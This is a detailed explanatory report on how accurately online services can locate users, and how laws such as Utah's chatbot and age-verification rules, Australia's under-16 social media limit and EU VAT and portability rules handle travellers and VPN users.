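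| *Through the Looking Glass* | Public test servers | Not the focus | City right for 78.3% in the best database |

IPv4 is the older kind of address and IPv6 the newer, longer kind. The IPv6 figures are less alarming than they look, because many of the addresses that Marques and Gasser checked belong to routers and the servers of large websites, which are harder to locate than households and never send prompts to a chatbot. An entry counts as possible if no measurement rules it out, so some of the entries that passed will still be wrong, and the percentages should not be read as accuracy rates.

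The study by Nabi and colleagues is the best guide to ordinary users. It supports MaxMind's claim that the country is right more than 99% of the time, but doesn't confirm the 99.8% figure. An error rate of 0.9% rather than 0.2% would put more than four times as many people under the wrong country's rules. The researchers also removed addresses that appeared at more than one measuring device or school, because these probably belonged to VPNs or shared connections. This was sensible for testing databases, but the figure therefore leaves out many of the users who are hardest to locate.

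*Through the Looking Glass* also found that delay measurements disproved the published location of at least one server for 9 of the 18 operators. Some of the errors that researchers attribute to databases may therefore be errors in the published locations used to test those databases.

Accuracy depends heavily on where the user is. Nabi and colleagues counted a database entry as a failure if its location was off by more than 100 km. Depending on the database, 9% to 20% of entries failed in Europe, 53% to 61% in Asia and 66% to 72% in Africa. Most of the Asian errors were still within the right country, so they would cause few problems in applying national rules but many in applying provincial ones.

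### Why state laws depend on the weaker figure

Providers can use the 99.8% figure for national laws such as Australia's, at least for the part of the test that depends on where someone is. They can't use it for Utah's chatbot law, because they have to tell Utah from Nevada, and MaxMind estimates that it gets the state wrong for about one in five American addresses. The same is true of any other state law that protects people in the state, including Illinois's AI therapy act if it depends on where the user is. *IP Geolocation is Critical for Compliance*, Barnes's submission to the IAB workshop, describes a growing number of legal demands on internet services, such as Mississippi's age-verification law.

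None of the tests in the table checks the 80% figure. Nabi and colleagues measured errors in kilometres and counted wrong countries, but didn't report results for US states. The figure is a national average, so accuracy in Utah could be higher or lower. It is also a percentage of addresses, rather than of the people the law protects. Many customers can share a single mobile address, so if the errors are concentrated in mobile networks, more than a fifth of users could be placed in the wrong state.

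Sometimes a lookup returns a country but no state. MaxMind leaves out the smaller area when it isn't confident, and advises customers to use the larger one instead. A provider that learns only that a user is in the United States still has to decide whether to give her Utah's protections, without knowing whether she is in Utah.

Some industries have already concluded that IP addresses aren't good enough. Sports betting companies in some American states have to know which side of a tribal land boundary a customer is on, and GeoComply built its business selling location checks because an IP lookup can't show this. Some workshop participants said that IP geolocation was becoming less useful for compliance in general, because it makes errors and users can easily get round it. For this view, Iyengar and colleagues cite a paper from GeoComply, which has a commercial interest in it. APNIC Labs, which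 has less at stake, considers IP location "tolerably useful" for national rules but criticises it heavily for anything finer, and the accuracy figures fit that judgement.

### Connections that mislead

Many of the errors come from certain kinds of connection that regularly give the wrong place, and a better database can only partly correct them. Mobile networks are the most common example. A phone's traffic travels through the carrier's network to a gateway, which may be in another state, and joins the internet there. If a carrier sends traffic from St George, in southern Utah, through a gateway in Las Vegas, a database that correctly locates the gateway will place the phone in Nevada.

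The carrier may also give the same address to customers hundreds of kilometres apart within a few minutes. About 70% of the mobile address ranges that Nabi and colleagues could check covered places more than 100 km apart, but the database lists only one location for each range. Near a border, a stationary phone can appear to move back and forth between two countries. All four databases were about equally inaccurate on mobile networks, which suggests that the errors come from how carriers use addresses and that switching vendors wouldn't help much. Nearly all of the mobile observations came from schools outside the richest countries, so the median error of about 200 km may not hold for American phones.

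Shared addresses are common on fixed lines too. There aren't enough IPv4 addresses for everyone, so internet providers put many customers behind one address. If those customers live in two states, no single location entry can be right for all of them.

Corporate networks can make employees appear to be wherever the company's gateway is. The woman from Munich who used her work laptop in Moab appeared to be in the Netherlands because her employer's gateway was there. Vendors can often learn where ordinary users of an address are by observing traffic, but MaxMind warns that this works less well for companies, whose employees connect from home and while travelling.

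Privacy relays obscure a user's location less than VPNs do. Apple's iCloud Private Relay replaces the address that websites see, but unlike a VPN, it doesn't let the user choose a distant country. MaxMind says that users of such services should be in the "general geographic region" of the address they appear to have, and that it checks the regions the operators report. This is probably precise enough for a national rule, but it may not be for a state rule, because a general region can cross a state line.

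Locating a satellite user by IP address can give the wrong country in two ways. Starlink's customers connect through a dish to a satellite, and the traffic comes down at a ground station that may be in another country. Many French customers join the internet in Germany, Italy or Britain. A database that located the exit point would put them under the wrong country's law, so Starlink publishes a geofeed with a different location, which APNIC Labs believes is generally the one the customer gave when signing the contract. That fixes the problem for people at home, but if a family from Lyon takes its dish on holiday to Croatia, the geofeed still places them in France.

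Whether listing the contract address is an error depends on the connecting factor. Under a law based on presence, such as Utah's, the address is wrong as soon as the customer travels. But it is better evidence than the customer's actual location if the law is based on ordinary residence, as Australia's age limit is. To tell which laws the entry is suitable for, a provider would need to know that it is a contract address, and the geofeed format has no way to record that.

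Smaller satellite operators are less consistent, and MaxMind says even the country can be hard to establish for some of them. Nabi and colleagues found 167 satellite observations from Fiji that both MaxMind and IP2Location placed in the United States. This mistake is rare in a worldwide sample, but it can affect almost everyone who uses a particular service in a small country.

An aircraft with Starlink keeps the same IP addresses for the whole flight, even if it lands on the other side of the world. Starlink gives these connections a fixed country and region, and geofeeds couldn't track a plane anyway because they take days to reach the databases. It is also unclear which location would be correct. APNIC Labs cites the Tokyo Convention, under which passengers on an international flight are subject to the law of the aircraft's country of registration. But the convention deals with offences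 on board, and it is far from clear that it settles whether a passenger over Salt Lake City is "located in" Utah when she opens a therapy chatbot.

### VPN exits that aren't where they claim to be

A commercial VPN lets the user pick an exit country from a list, but the traffic often exits from a different country. When a connection shows a Bahamian address, both the user and the exit point may therefore be outside the Bahamas. In *Should You Trust Your VPN Location?*, an IPinfo study, Dowling, Martins and Donnini tested 20 popular VPN services and found that 17 sent some traffic out through a different country from the one they advertised.

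The researchers collected each service's claims from its website, apps and configuration files, then connected to the listed locations and recorded about 150,000 exit addresses. They measured the delay to each address from IPinfo's network of more than 1,200 measuring points, used it to work out the country, and compared that country with the advertised one. Only Mullvad, IVPN and Windscribe matched at every location. Some 38 countries appeared on at least one service's list, but no service had a measured exit in any of those countries.

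Five VPN services offered exits in the Bahamas, but all five exits were in the United States. NordVPN's Bahamian address answered a probe in Miami in 0.27 milliseconds, which puts the machine within about 28 km of the probe. The nearest Bahamian island is roughly 80 km from Miami, so the machine can't be in the Bahamas. Two services offered exits in Mogadishu, Somalia, but their exits were in Nice and London.

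VPN companies do this because reliable data centres are scarce in some countries, and a server there may expose the company and its users to local surveillance or seizure. A company may, for example, rent a server in Miami and declare in its registry record or geofeed that the addresses are in the Bahamas. Databases that rely on such declarations then list them there. IPinfo found that widely used databases put about 8,000 exit addresses, roughly 5% of those tested, in the wrong country. In a smaller set of 736 exits where IPinfo disagreed with other databases, the median distance between the two locations was about 3,100 km.

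IPinfo has an obvious interest in these results, because it sells a database built on delay measurements and advertises it throughout the article. It also used its own measurements to determine which answers were correct. The summary table combines "virtual" locations with ones that IPinfo couldn't measure, so its percentages aren't rates of proven mismatch. The individual examples are still convincing, because a delay of under a millisecond physically limits how far the signal can have travelled, regardless of whether IPinfo's other data is reliable, and anyone with a probe in Miami can repeat the test.

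The study matters less to a company trying to apply the right law than its headline suggests. Moving an address from Nassau to Miami corrects the location of a machine, but the person using it might be in Provo or Berlin. A provider that switched to IPinfo's database would wrongly place that person in Florida instead of the Bahamas. The label that identifies the address as a VPN is more useful than either location, because it shows that the provider needs evidence other than the connection.

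## Other evidence of location, and how to treat travellers

A provider that can't rely on the user's connection to locate her can check her device, account and payment records, or ask her. Most of this evidence is good for showing either where she is now or where she usually lives, but not both. Her phone's position is strong evidence under Utah's chatbot law, which depends on presence, but weak evidence under Australia's age limit, which depends on residence. A billing address is weak evidence under the Utah law and strong evidence under the Australian one.

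### What each signal shows

| Signal | Best evidence of | How fast it goes stale | Ease of faking | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPS or Wi-Fi position | Presence of the device | Within minutes near a border | Easy in a browser, harder in an app that looks for it | High, as it can reveal a home or a clinic |
| Time zone | Presence, roughly | Updates on arrival if set automatically | Very easy | Low |
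| SIM country | Residence, by country | Months after a move | Takes a foreign SIM | Low |
| Phone number | Residence when she got the number | Years | Fairly easy, as people can rent numbers | Moderate, as it identifies her |
| Billing address | Residence | Whenever she forgets to update it | Easy unless the bank checks it | Moderate |
| Payment card | The issuing bank's country | Years | Takes a foreign or borrowed card | Moderate |
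| App-store region | Residence when she set up the account | Months or years | Takes some effort | Low |
| Language | Neither, on its own | Seldom changes | Very easy | Low |
| Self-declaration | Whatever the provider asks about | Depends on the question | Very easy | Low |

A phone works out its position from the timing of satellite signals. Indoors it can also recognise nearby Wi-Fi networks and look up where they are. Either method is usually accurate to within tens of metres, but a website or app gets the result only if the user gives permission. Most desktop computers have no satellite receiver. If they can't recognise any Wi-Fi networks either, the browser may estimate the location from the IP address, so a "device location" is sometimes just an IP address lookup.

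Even a perfectly accurate reading gives the location of the device, not the person using it. The accountant in Portugal who operates her office desktop from a tablet would appear to be in Norway, because the desktop is there.

The time zone is cruder, but a website can often read it without permission, and it can expose a wrong IP lookup. Utah is on Mountain Time and nearly all of Nevada is on Pacific Time. If a phone in St George reaches the internet through Las Vegas, its IP address points to Nevada, but its time zone suggests Utah. The time zone can't be used to distinguish Utah from Colorado, though, because both are on Mountain Time.

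A SIM card contains a three-digit country code, such as 505 for Australia, which stays the same when its owner roams abroad. The code is therefore better evidence of the owner's home country than of her current location, unless she is using a travel SIM, which may come from a third country. US codes don't identify a state.

Users often provide their billing address, card details and app-store region at the same time, when they first set up an account. If they have moved since, all three will be wrong, so three matching records may be little better evidence of location than one.

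Self-declaration is underrated as evidence of location for rules that benefit the user. A user has no reason to lie about being in Utah if the only result is that the chatbot company protects her data, but she has a strong reason to lie if a truthful answer would make her lose her account.

### Two pieces of evidence for EU tax

The EU's tax rules contain its most exact method for combining these signals. A company that sells digital services to European consumers generally has to work out each customer's country to charge the right value added tax (VAT). The country depends on where the customer has a permanent address or usually lives. If these differ, usual residence takes priority unless there is evidence that the customer uses the service at the permanent address. A student from Lyon who lives in Berlin would normally count as a customer in Germany.

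Implementing Regulation 282/2011, in the version consolidated by the European Union (2025), lets the seller presume a country from two items of evidence that do not contradict each other. The listed items are:

- the customer's billing address;
- the device's IP address, or any other method of geolocation;
- bank details, such as where the account is or the billing address the bank holds;
- the SIM's country code;
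- the location of the landline that carries the service;
- other commercially relevant information.

For some services, one fact is enough to locate the customer. If she receives the service through her landline, the seller can presume that she lives where the line is installed. If she receives it through a mobile network, the seller can presume that she lives in the SIM's country. A seller who wants to use a different location needs three items of evidence that all indicate it.

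Small sellers based in the EU also need only one item from the list if their sales of this kind stay within €100,000 a year, but that item has to come from someone other than the seller or the customer, such as a bank. The EU acknowledged in the preamble to the amendment on small sellers that collecting two items was "extremely burdensome" in some circumstances.

Suppose a chatbot customer gives a Munich address and pays from a German bank account, but connects through the Netherlands. The seller has two items of evidence that agree on Germany, which is all the rule requires. The seller may also count an address the customer typed and the same address from her bank as two items, although these are hardly independent. This is tolerable for tax, because an error usually means that the wrong treasury gets the money.

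Under VAT rules, only the circumstances at the time of the taxable event count, even if the customer later uses the service differently. A provider that used the VAT record to apply a residence rule would therefore need to keep it up to date. The record is almost useless for a presence rule. It also covers only people who pay, so the provider of a free chatbot may have no comparable record for most of its users.

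### Australia's list of signals

eSafety, the Australian regulator, lists seven kinds of evidence that may show that an account holder usually lives in Australia even if the connection appears to come from abroad:

- IP addresses;
- GPS or other location services;
- the device's language and time settings;
- a device identifier;
- an Australian phone number;
- settings in the app store, operating system or account;
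- photos, tags, connections, engagement and activity.

The list sets no minimum number of signals and does not rank them. Two matching items on the European list settle the customer's country for VAT, whereas eSafety expects location signals, together with signs that the user is under 16, to trigger an age check or a new review of an account that has already passed one. A mistake at this stage does not necessarily close an account, but it can put an adult through an unnecessary check.

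IP addresses and GPS readings show where a user is, and become evidence of residence only as they accumulate. A spokesperson for Snap, Snapchat's owner, told Information Age for *VPNs won't save teens from social media ban* that the company determines eligibility by where an account has been active over the past month. Meta said only that it considers signals beyond the IP address. According to TechRadar's *Australia expects platforms to "stop under-16s from using VPNs"*, a sudden switch to a foreign connection is unlikely to convince a platform after years of Australian ones.

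A month is long enough that a weekend in Bali should make little difference, but it is a short period for deciding where a child ordinarily lives, since some family holidays last longer. Snap doesn't explain in its statement how it weighs a month split between two countries.

eSafety may still change its guidance to platforms. In May 2026, Clayton Utz's *Social media minimum age restrictions* reported that eSafety would review the guidance by June and ask for comments. But the timeline in eSafety's *Social media age restrictions*, last updated on 21 July, lists only the original September 2025 edition, and eSafety's *Regulatory guidance*, last updated in May, mentions no revision. The July page gives a maximum fine of A$54.6 million instead of A$49.5 million.

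This method intrudes considerably on people's privacy. Australia's privacy regulator, the OAIC, warns children in its *SMMA Fact Sheet for children* that platforms might look at their Wi-Fi information, GPS position, photos, tags and connections, including material other people have shared. A platform can't limit these checks to Australian children, because it doesn't yet know who they are. Platforms aren't allowed to force anyone to prove their age with government ID, which protects people from one intrusion but probably makes inference from their behaviour more attractive to platforms.

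### Checking the position of every bettor

American online sportsbooks apply one of the strictest presence tests in ordinary commerce. A state licence generally lets a company take bets only from people who are physically in that state, wherever they live. A company licensed in New Jersey can therefore take a bet from a Texan visiting the state, but that licence doesn't let it take one from a New Jersey resident who is in Texas.

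The betting app therefore requests the device's position. Location-checking companies such as GeoComply compare satellite, Wi-Fi and network evidence. They also look for software that fakes a position or lets someone elsewhere control the device. The check for remote control solves the problem in the accountant's case. If the evidence is missing or contradictory, the customer can't bet.

A single location check at login isn't enough, because people move. A passenger seven miles from the state line and travelling at 70 miles an hour will cross it in six minutes. A check every half-hour might suit someone in the middle of a large state, but it could detect her crossing too late. More frequent checks near a border reduce these errors, but they also create a more detailed record of the user's movements.

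Gambling customers usually have to prove their identity anyway, and they want the company to pay out. Someone who opens a chatbot to talk about depression may not want to reveal where she is. A chatbot company that copied the sportsbooks' default would refuse to serve her until she did. Utah's law doesn't require that, and a company that can't locate her can still give her the law's protections.

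### Rules that follow a subscriber abroad

*Regulation (EU) 2017/1128 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), known as the Portability Regulation, treats travellers in the opposite way to Utah. If a woman from Warsaw watches a paid film service during a week in Lisbon, the law treats her as watching in Poland. The provider has to give her the same catalogue on the same range of devices, at no extra charge. It doesn't need a licence to show her the films in Portugal, as the European Commission's *Report on the application of Regulation (EU) 2017/1128* (2022) explains.

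The provider therefore has to know where she has her "actual and stable residence". It verifies this when she signs up and when she renews, using no more than two of eleven permitted kinds of evidence. Eight can stand alone, including an identity document, payment details, a utility bill and a contract for internet or telephone service. The other three are a billing or postal address, the subscriber's declaration and an IP check. Each of these must be combined with one of the eight, unless it is a postal address that appears in a public official register.

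VAT law requires at least two items of evidence, to protect tax revenue from careless sellers. The Portability Regulation allows at most two, to stop providers from collecting too much data about subscribers. It also lets rightholders waive verification, in which case the contract alone is enough to establish where the subscriber lives.

If the provider later has reasonable doubts, it can repeat the check, and this time an IP lookup alone is enough. But it may record the result only in binary form, which in this example means whether she connected from Poland, not that she was in Lisbon. It must destroy the data immediately after each verification and may not share it with film companies or anyone else.

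These limits protect privacy but make it hard to notice that somebody has moved. One connection from Lisbon doesn't show that a subscriber has moved there, because the regulation is meant to let subscribers connect while travelling. Six months of such connections would be informative, but the provider can't keep records of the checks that would reveal the pattern. Snap's method depends on this kind of history, which the European rule requires providers to destroy.

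The regulation covers subscribers who are abroad for "a limited period of time" but doesn't say how long that is. Providers can't set their own time limit, because a contract term that limits portability to a set period is unenforceable. According to the European Commission, some tried anyway in the first weeks. In June 2018 its officials wrote to national authorities about time limits, excessive requests for information and regular IP checks to monitor where subscribers were.

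Long stays are uncommon, so the vagueness causes few problems. In a 2019 survey cited by the Commission, 78% of the people who had used a subscription elsewhere in the EU did so during a stay of two weeks or less, and 8% during a stay of more than a month. For many providers, fewer than 5% of subscribers used the service abroad. Over 80% of the providers surveyed for the Commission's study had received no complaints about portability.

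A chatbot subscription probably falls outside the regulation, which covers audiovisual services and services whose main feature is access to copyright works and similar material. The regulation is still a useful model for legislators because it removes the need to track travellers. They would have to write its approach into each law, however, because a provider can't decide for itself that a German in Utah is legally in Germany.

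### How Apple combines account and position

Apple has used both residence and presence to decide who gets certain features. When it launched Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, in October 2024, it withheld them from iPhones in the EU only if the owner's Apple account was registered to an EU country. An American on holiday in Paris could therefore use them, as could a Parisian on holiday in New York. Apple ended that restriction in spring 2025.

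From 2024, EU competition law required Apple to allow alternative app stores. Apple again checked the account's country and the phone's location, and here both had to be in the EU before the owner could install such a store. Apple would therefore refuse both the Parisian in New York and the American in Paris.

The two policies use the same evidence but have opposite effects on travellers. In both, Apple limited the special treatment to people with two ties to the EU, which kept the group small. One signal from outside the EU was therefore enough for a user to avoid the Apple Intelligence restriction, but also enough to lose the app store benefit.

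Apple softened the second rule with a grace period. Apps that the owner had already installed from an alternative store kept working abroad, and the store could keep updating them for 30 days after the phone left the EU. The phone checked its own location and sent Apple its eligibility but not its coordinates. A chatbot provider could use the same on-device check to apply a state rule, since it needs to know only which state the user is in.

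A 30-day allowance works for a company's own feature policy, and perhaps for a residence rule. It would violate Utah's law, which protects visitors starting with their first conversation in the state.

Apple has also used a phone's place of sale, which never changes. In 2025, iPhones bought in mainland China couldn't run Apple Intelligence, wherever their owners took them. The place of sale is easy to prove and hard to fake, but it is weak evidence of who is using a second-hand phone or where they are.

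### Crossing a border and moving house

Wendover, Utah, adjoins West Wendover, Nevada. If someone starts a conversation with a therapy chatbot in Wendover and continues it after walking into West Wendover, she is a Utah user for only part of it. The company could record the location of each message and apply Utah's data rules only to those sent from Utah, but it would then have to track her closely to protect her privacy. Applying Utah's rules to the whole conversation would be simpler.

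VAT law avoids similar problems by fixing the location at one moment. If a company provides Wi-Fi or another service that passengers can receive only on board a train, ship or aircraft travelling within the EU, the relevant country is the one where the journey began, so no one has to work out when the passengers crossed a border. Utah's chatbot law has no such rule, so its test depends on where the passenger is at the time.

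Saved locations can go out of date without the provider noticing. A phone's location from breakfast may be useless by evening, whereas a two-year-old billing address is often still right. A provider that stores only "Utah" can't tell whether it came from a phone or a billing address, so it should also store the source and date, and let phone locations expire much sooner than addresses. A provider that applies only a presence rule may not need to keep the phone's location after the session.

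Platforms can apply the wrong country's rules to people who have just moved. A family that leaves Sydney for good may keep its Australian SIMs, cards and app-store accounts for months, so a platform will go on applying the age limit to children it no longer covers. A family arriving in Sydney looks foreign on the same evidence, so the platform may fail to apply the limit to its 14-year-old for just as long. Recent location data shows both changes sooner but can't distinguish a move from a long trip. Asking the family may provide the best evidence, because they know whether they intend to stay, and a lease or an enrolment letter can support their answer if the platform doubts it.

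### One set of signals, two answers

Suppose a 15-year-old from Melbourne has spent 18 days skiing with his family in Park City, Utah. It is mid-January, during the Australian school holidays. On his phone he has an account with a social platform that Australia's age limit covers, and a chatbot whose maker sells it as help with anxiety. His mother pays for the chatbot. Each company sees the same evidence:

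| Signal | What it indicates | Weight for Utah's chatbot law | Weight for Australia's age limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| IP address | Melbourne | None once explained | Slight |
| Phone position, two minutes old | Park City, Utah | Strong | Slight |
| Automatic time zone | Mountain Time | Supports Utah | Slight |
| SIM and phone number | Australia | None | Moderate |
| App-store region and card | Australia | None | Moderate |
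| Activity in the past 30 days | 18 days in Utah, 12 in Melbourne | None | Fits a holiday or a move |
| Activity in the previous two years | Melbourne | None | Strong |
| Country in his profile | United States | Doesn't name a state | Slight, as he has a reason to lie |

Counting signals and the VAT method would both place him in Melbourne tonight. The two matching items for the VAT method would be the card and the IP address.

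For Utah's law, the chatbot company should start with the phone's position, because it is the only recent evidence precise enough to identify the state. The time zone is consistent with that position. The IP address isn't, but the mismatch could be innocent, because mobile carriers often send a roaming customer's traffic back through the home network before it reaches the internet. His SIM, card and app store are all compatible with a trip abroad. If the company finds no sign of a faked position or remote control, it should treat him as a Utah user.

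If he had refused to share his position, the company would have only an Australian address and a clock setting that Utah shares with several other states. It could ask whether he is in Utah. He has little reason to lie, and if he doesn't answer, the company can make the disclosures and protect his data anyway.

The social platform has to decide where he ordinarily lives. Two years of activity in Melbourne, an Australian SIM and a ski trip that falls within the school holidays all suggest that he is only visiting Utah, so the platform should treat him as an Australian resident and start an age check. If it looked only at the past month and chose the country with the most days, his 18 days in Utah would outweigh his 12 in Melbourne, and it would not apply the Australian age limit.

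The answer could change if he were still in Utah in March, with an American SIM and a pattern of use that fitted an American school day. His mother might have taken a job in Salt Lake City, and his ordinary residence might have changed even though her card and his app store were still Australian. Counting days over a year would handle the skiing holiday correctly but take about six months to detect the move.

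## VPN users and how much effort the law demands

The boy in Park City did not disguise his connection, so both companies could locate him from evidence they already had. Someone who uses a VPN to escape a rule removes some of that evidence. A company that fails to detect that person may unknowingly break the law, depending on how much effort the law demands. A 2026 Utah law makes pornography sites responsible for every user who is actually in the state. The EU Court accepts effective technical measures, Australia requires reasonable steps, and American sanctions officials have penalised companies for ignoring location data they already held.

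### Yahoo, Google and imperfect filters

Courts dealt with imperfect location checks well before VPNs became a consumer product. In 2000, the French anti-racism group LICRA and a union of Jewish students sued Yahoo in Paris because people in France could view auctions of Nazi memorabilia on its American site. Displaying such objects was an offence in France but legal in the United States. In May, Judge Jean-Jacques Gomez ordered Yahoo to make the auctions impossible to reach from France. Yahoo replied that it couldn't, because it had no reliable way to tell which visitors were in France.

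Gomez appointed three experts, including Vint Cerf, one of the internet's designers. They estimated that Yahoo could recognise about 70% of users in France from their IP addresses. Many of the others used networks like AOL's, which made French customers appear to be in Virginia. If Yahoo also asked visitors with ambiguous addresses to declare their nationality, that share could approach 90%. Cerf had reservations about relying on visitors' answers, because people could lie.

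In November, Gomez gave Yahoo three months to comply and set a penalty of 100,000 francs for each day after that. He knew that the filter would miss at least one French user in ten, and more if Cerf was right that users would lie about their location. He also pointed out that Yahoo already showed French-language advertisements to visitors from France, so it could locate them when it had a commercial reason to.

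The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar problem in 2019, in a dispute between Google and CNIL, France's data-protection authority. People in the EU can ask a search engine to remove certain links from the results for their name. CNIL wanted Google to remove the links worldwide and fined it €100,000 for refusing. Google had offered to hide them from anyone whose IP address appeared to be in the requester's country.

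In *Google v CNIL*, the Court held that EU law required Google to remove the links from its versions for all EU countries, but not worldwide. Where necessary, Google also had to add measures that would "effectively prevent or, at the very least, seriously discourage" people in the EU from reaching the links. Having to find and turn on a VPN probably discourages most people, but the Court left it to the French court to decide whether Google's measures were good enough.

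### Effective measures: Anne Frank's manuscripts

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled directly on VPNs in *Anne Frank Fonds v Anne Frank Stichting* on 9 July 2026. The Anne Frank Fund holds the copyright in Anne Frank's writings. Part of that copyright lasts until 2037 in the Netherlands, but it has expired in Belgium and several other EU countries. In 2021, the separate Anne Frank Foundation and two scholarly bodies published a free Dutch-language edition of the manuscripts online.

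The website blocked visitors whose IP addresses were in countries where the copyright still applied. Everyone else had to click a green box to declare that they were in a country where it had expired. A reader in Amsterdam could therefore get in by setting a VPN to Belgium and clicking the box. The Fund sued, arguing that the publishers were making the manuscripts available to the Dutch public without its permission. It lost twice in the Dutch courts, which found that the publishers had made reasonable efforts to keep Dutch readers out. The Fund then appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which asked the EU Court how to interpret the copyright directive.

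The judges reasoned that a publisher in this position must allow access only to people in countries where the work is out of copyright. If it does so with effective technological measures, it shows that it intends to exclude the Dutch public and is therefore not communicating the work to that public, even if a Dutch reader gets around them. The case therefore depended on what "effective" means.

The judges held that a measure does not have to work perfectly to count as effective. A national court has to ask whether the measure suits its purpose and goes no further than necessary. It also has to consider whether another measure would protect the copyright holder about as well while interfering less with other people, and compare the cost and practicality of the alternatives. The court also has to take into account the state of technology and the ways to get around the measure.

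By those criteria, a geoblock seems effective if it is "state of the art" and suitable for preventing unauthorised access. A VPN's ability to defeat it is not decisive "in itself and in all circumstances". If it were, the Fund could in effect use Dutch copyright to stop Belgians from reading a work that is free of copyright in Belgium. The publishers might have kept out more Dutch readers with passwords or something like a library terminal, but this would probably have placed a disproportionate burden on readers elsewhere.

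The green box did not count as an effective measure, because it works only if the visitor answers honestly. Cerf had raised the same objection in Paris twenty-six years earlier. It also counts against any AI company that relies on a sign-up box saying "I confirm that I am not in a restricted country". The objection is weaker for a rule that only benefits the user, such as Utah's chatbot law.

If the publishers' geoblock is ineffective, the publishers, not the VPN company, are responsible for the resulting communication to the Dutch public. A provider therefore can't shift responsibility to the user's VPN company.

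The EU Court left the Dutch court to decide whether this geoblock is state of the art, but didn't define the phrase. The hardest question may be whether a state-of-the-art geoblock has to use a list of known VPN addresses. The Fund could argue that it does, since many database vendors sell such lists. But if the website refused every address on a list, it would also turn away a Belgian student who uses her university's VPN. The EU Court's test requires the Dutch court to weigh that effect, so the answer isn't obvious.

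### How far a copyright ruling carries over

The Court's interpretation will bind other national courts that face a similar issue, according to its press release, *Copyright in the European Union and geo-blocking* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026). But the Court was interpreting the copyright directive and took its idea of an effective measure from a definition in that directive. It did not decide how hard a chatbot company must look for VPN users under the GDPR, the AI Act or a national law on children's safety.

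Some of the reasoning about the diary should also apply to chatbots. A country that demanded a perfect geoblock would be imposing its own rule on people in countries that had chosen differently. *Google v CNIL*, a data-protection case, points the same way. If an EU country banned a chatbot feature that its neighbours allowed, the company offering it would have a good argument that a state-of-the-art geoblock was enough.

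The argument is weaker when each person who gets through does more harm. If a Dutch reader opens the manuscripts, the Fund loses some control over a text that is already free across the border. But if a user makes a sexualised picture of a woman in Utrecht, it may harm her severely, and few people elsewhere have a legitimate interest in making it. The same balancing test could then justify a much stricter measure.

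The judges were reluctant to make the manuscripts website require a login because that would have ended free and open access. A chatbot company whose users already log in and pay can't make that argument. It also already holds billing records and records of past connections, and checking them would take much less work than collecting them. A court might expect such a company to do more than look up IP addresses.

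### Actual location: Utah's rule for pornography sites

Utah took a stricter approach. Under the Utah State Legislature's *S.B. 73*, the Online Age Verification Amendments, a person is accessing a website from Utah if he "is actually located in the state", even if he uses a VPN, proxy server or other means to appear to be elsewhere. The rule took effect on 6 May 2026 and has no exception for a company that tried to determine his location.

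The law applies to commercial websites on which more than a third of the material is harmful to minors, which includes explicit sexual content, even if animated. Such a site must check the age of anyone in Utah who tries to view that material. Each violation can cost $2,500, and individuals can sue for damages if a minor gets through. A site that uses a state-approved age check is protected from complaints about the method, but not from liability for failing to check someone in Utah who appeared to be in Denver.

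The one-third threshold is hard to apply to generative AI because a chatbot has no fixed stock of pages to count. A general assistant would probably fall well below it. But the Act presumes that a site that markets itself as pornographic meets the threshold, so a company running an AI companion site with that branding would have to prove otherwise.

The same Act prohibits pornography sites from helping people use VPNs to avoid age checks, for example by publishing instructions. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), a digital-rights group, objects that this stops companies from giving truthful information about a lawful privacy tool. Biometric Update's *Utah age assurance law for VPN users takes effect this week* compares such instructions to selling a gun safe with a guide to picking its lock.

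The legislature requires age checks to protect children. In findings attached to a new tax on pornography sites, it cites rising anxiety, depression and self-harm among minors. It calls age verification an effective and minimally restrictive way to keep them from harmful material. The VPN rule is meant to stop companies from using disguised connections as an excuse. Margaret Busse, who runs the state's commerce department, told the Deseret News that the companies "are going to have to figure out the VPN problem".

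There is a reasonable case for holding companies responsible when a VPN hides a user's location. A parent in Provo can't redesign a website, and the company earns money from the visits. If it can escape liability by looking only at IP addresses, it has little reason to pay for anything better. But a strict rule may only lead a company to check more people, without helping it locate any of them.

### Is compliance impossible?

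Aylo, the Cyprus-based owner of Pornhub, sued before the rule took effect. It had already withdrawn its free pornography from Utah in response to an earlier law and was showing non-explicit material to anyone with a Utah IP address. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), Aylo argued that it could not comply because no technology reliably reveals where a VPN user is.

There is no complete list of VPN addresses, VPN companies keep changing them, and some traffic goes through private servers that no list includes. A user can also send his traffic through several servers in turn. Even if Aylo recognised a connection as a VPN, it would not know whether the user was in Utah or Sweden. The complaint quotes the bill's chief sponsor, Senator Calvin Musselman, as saying "I don't know the answer to that" when he was asked at a hearing how a company could find out.

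State officials disagreed. Katie Hass, the director of Utah's Division of Consumer Protection, told Utah Public Radio (2026) that the question was whether companies were willing to do it, "not whether they can do it". She cited online gambling in Nevada as an example. The comparison is only partly apt, because sportsbooks check the locations of customers who have accounts and want to be paid. Aylo says that more than 95% of visitors to its free sites have no registered account.

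Aylo's word "impossible" is also too strong. The company could comply without locating anyone, by checking the age of every visitor worldwide. It rejects this because about 86% of its visitors appear to be outside the United States and most people leave when a site asks for proof of age. It reports that its traffic fell by more than 80% on one platform in Louisiana and by about 75% in the United Kingdom, and estimates that a worldwide check would cost it almost 80% of its revenue. These are a plaintiff's figures, and some of the lost visitors may be minors whom the checks are meant to exclude. Still, they show why identifying users in Utah matters so much to the company.

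If Aylo blocked VPNs, it would lose legitimate users, including people outside Utah who use VPNs for privacy or work, and would still be liable for anyone in Utah whose VPN it failed to recognise. Demanding precise location data from everyone instead might conflict with privacy laws elsewhere, such as the GDPR's requirement to collect no more personal data than necessary.

Biometric Update, which covers the identity-checking industry, counters that critics confuse age checks with identity checks. A site can estimate a visitor's age from a face scan without learning his name or date of birth. Checking everyone this way would intrude less on privacy, but it would still burden people who live outside Utah and whose own law requires no check.

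The rule can also affect companies whose users aren't hiding their location. The Free Speech Coalition, an adult-industry association, warns in *New Utah Age-Verification Provisions Go Into Effect* (2026) that a person in Utah may have an IP address from a range associated with Arizona or Nevada. Databases often get the state wrong, as with the phone in St George, and each error could make a site liable just as a VPN could.

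### The injunction against Utah

On 24 September 2026, Judge David Barlow of the federal district court in Utah temporarily blocked the actual-location rule. KUER's *Federal judge blocks Utah's VPN update* (2026) reports that he called it "undisputed" that perfect geolocation doesn't yet exist. Utah's attorney general argued that the state wanted only a "reasonable effort", but Barlow said he had to judge the text the legislature had passed as well as how the attorney general proposed to enforce it.

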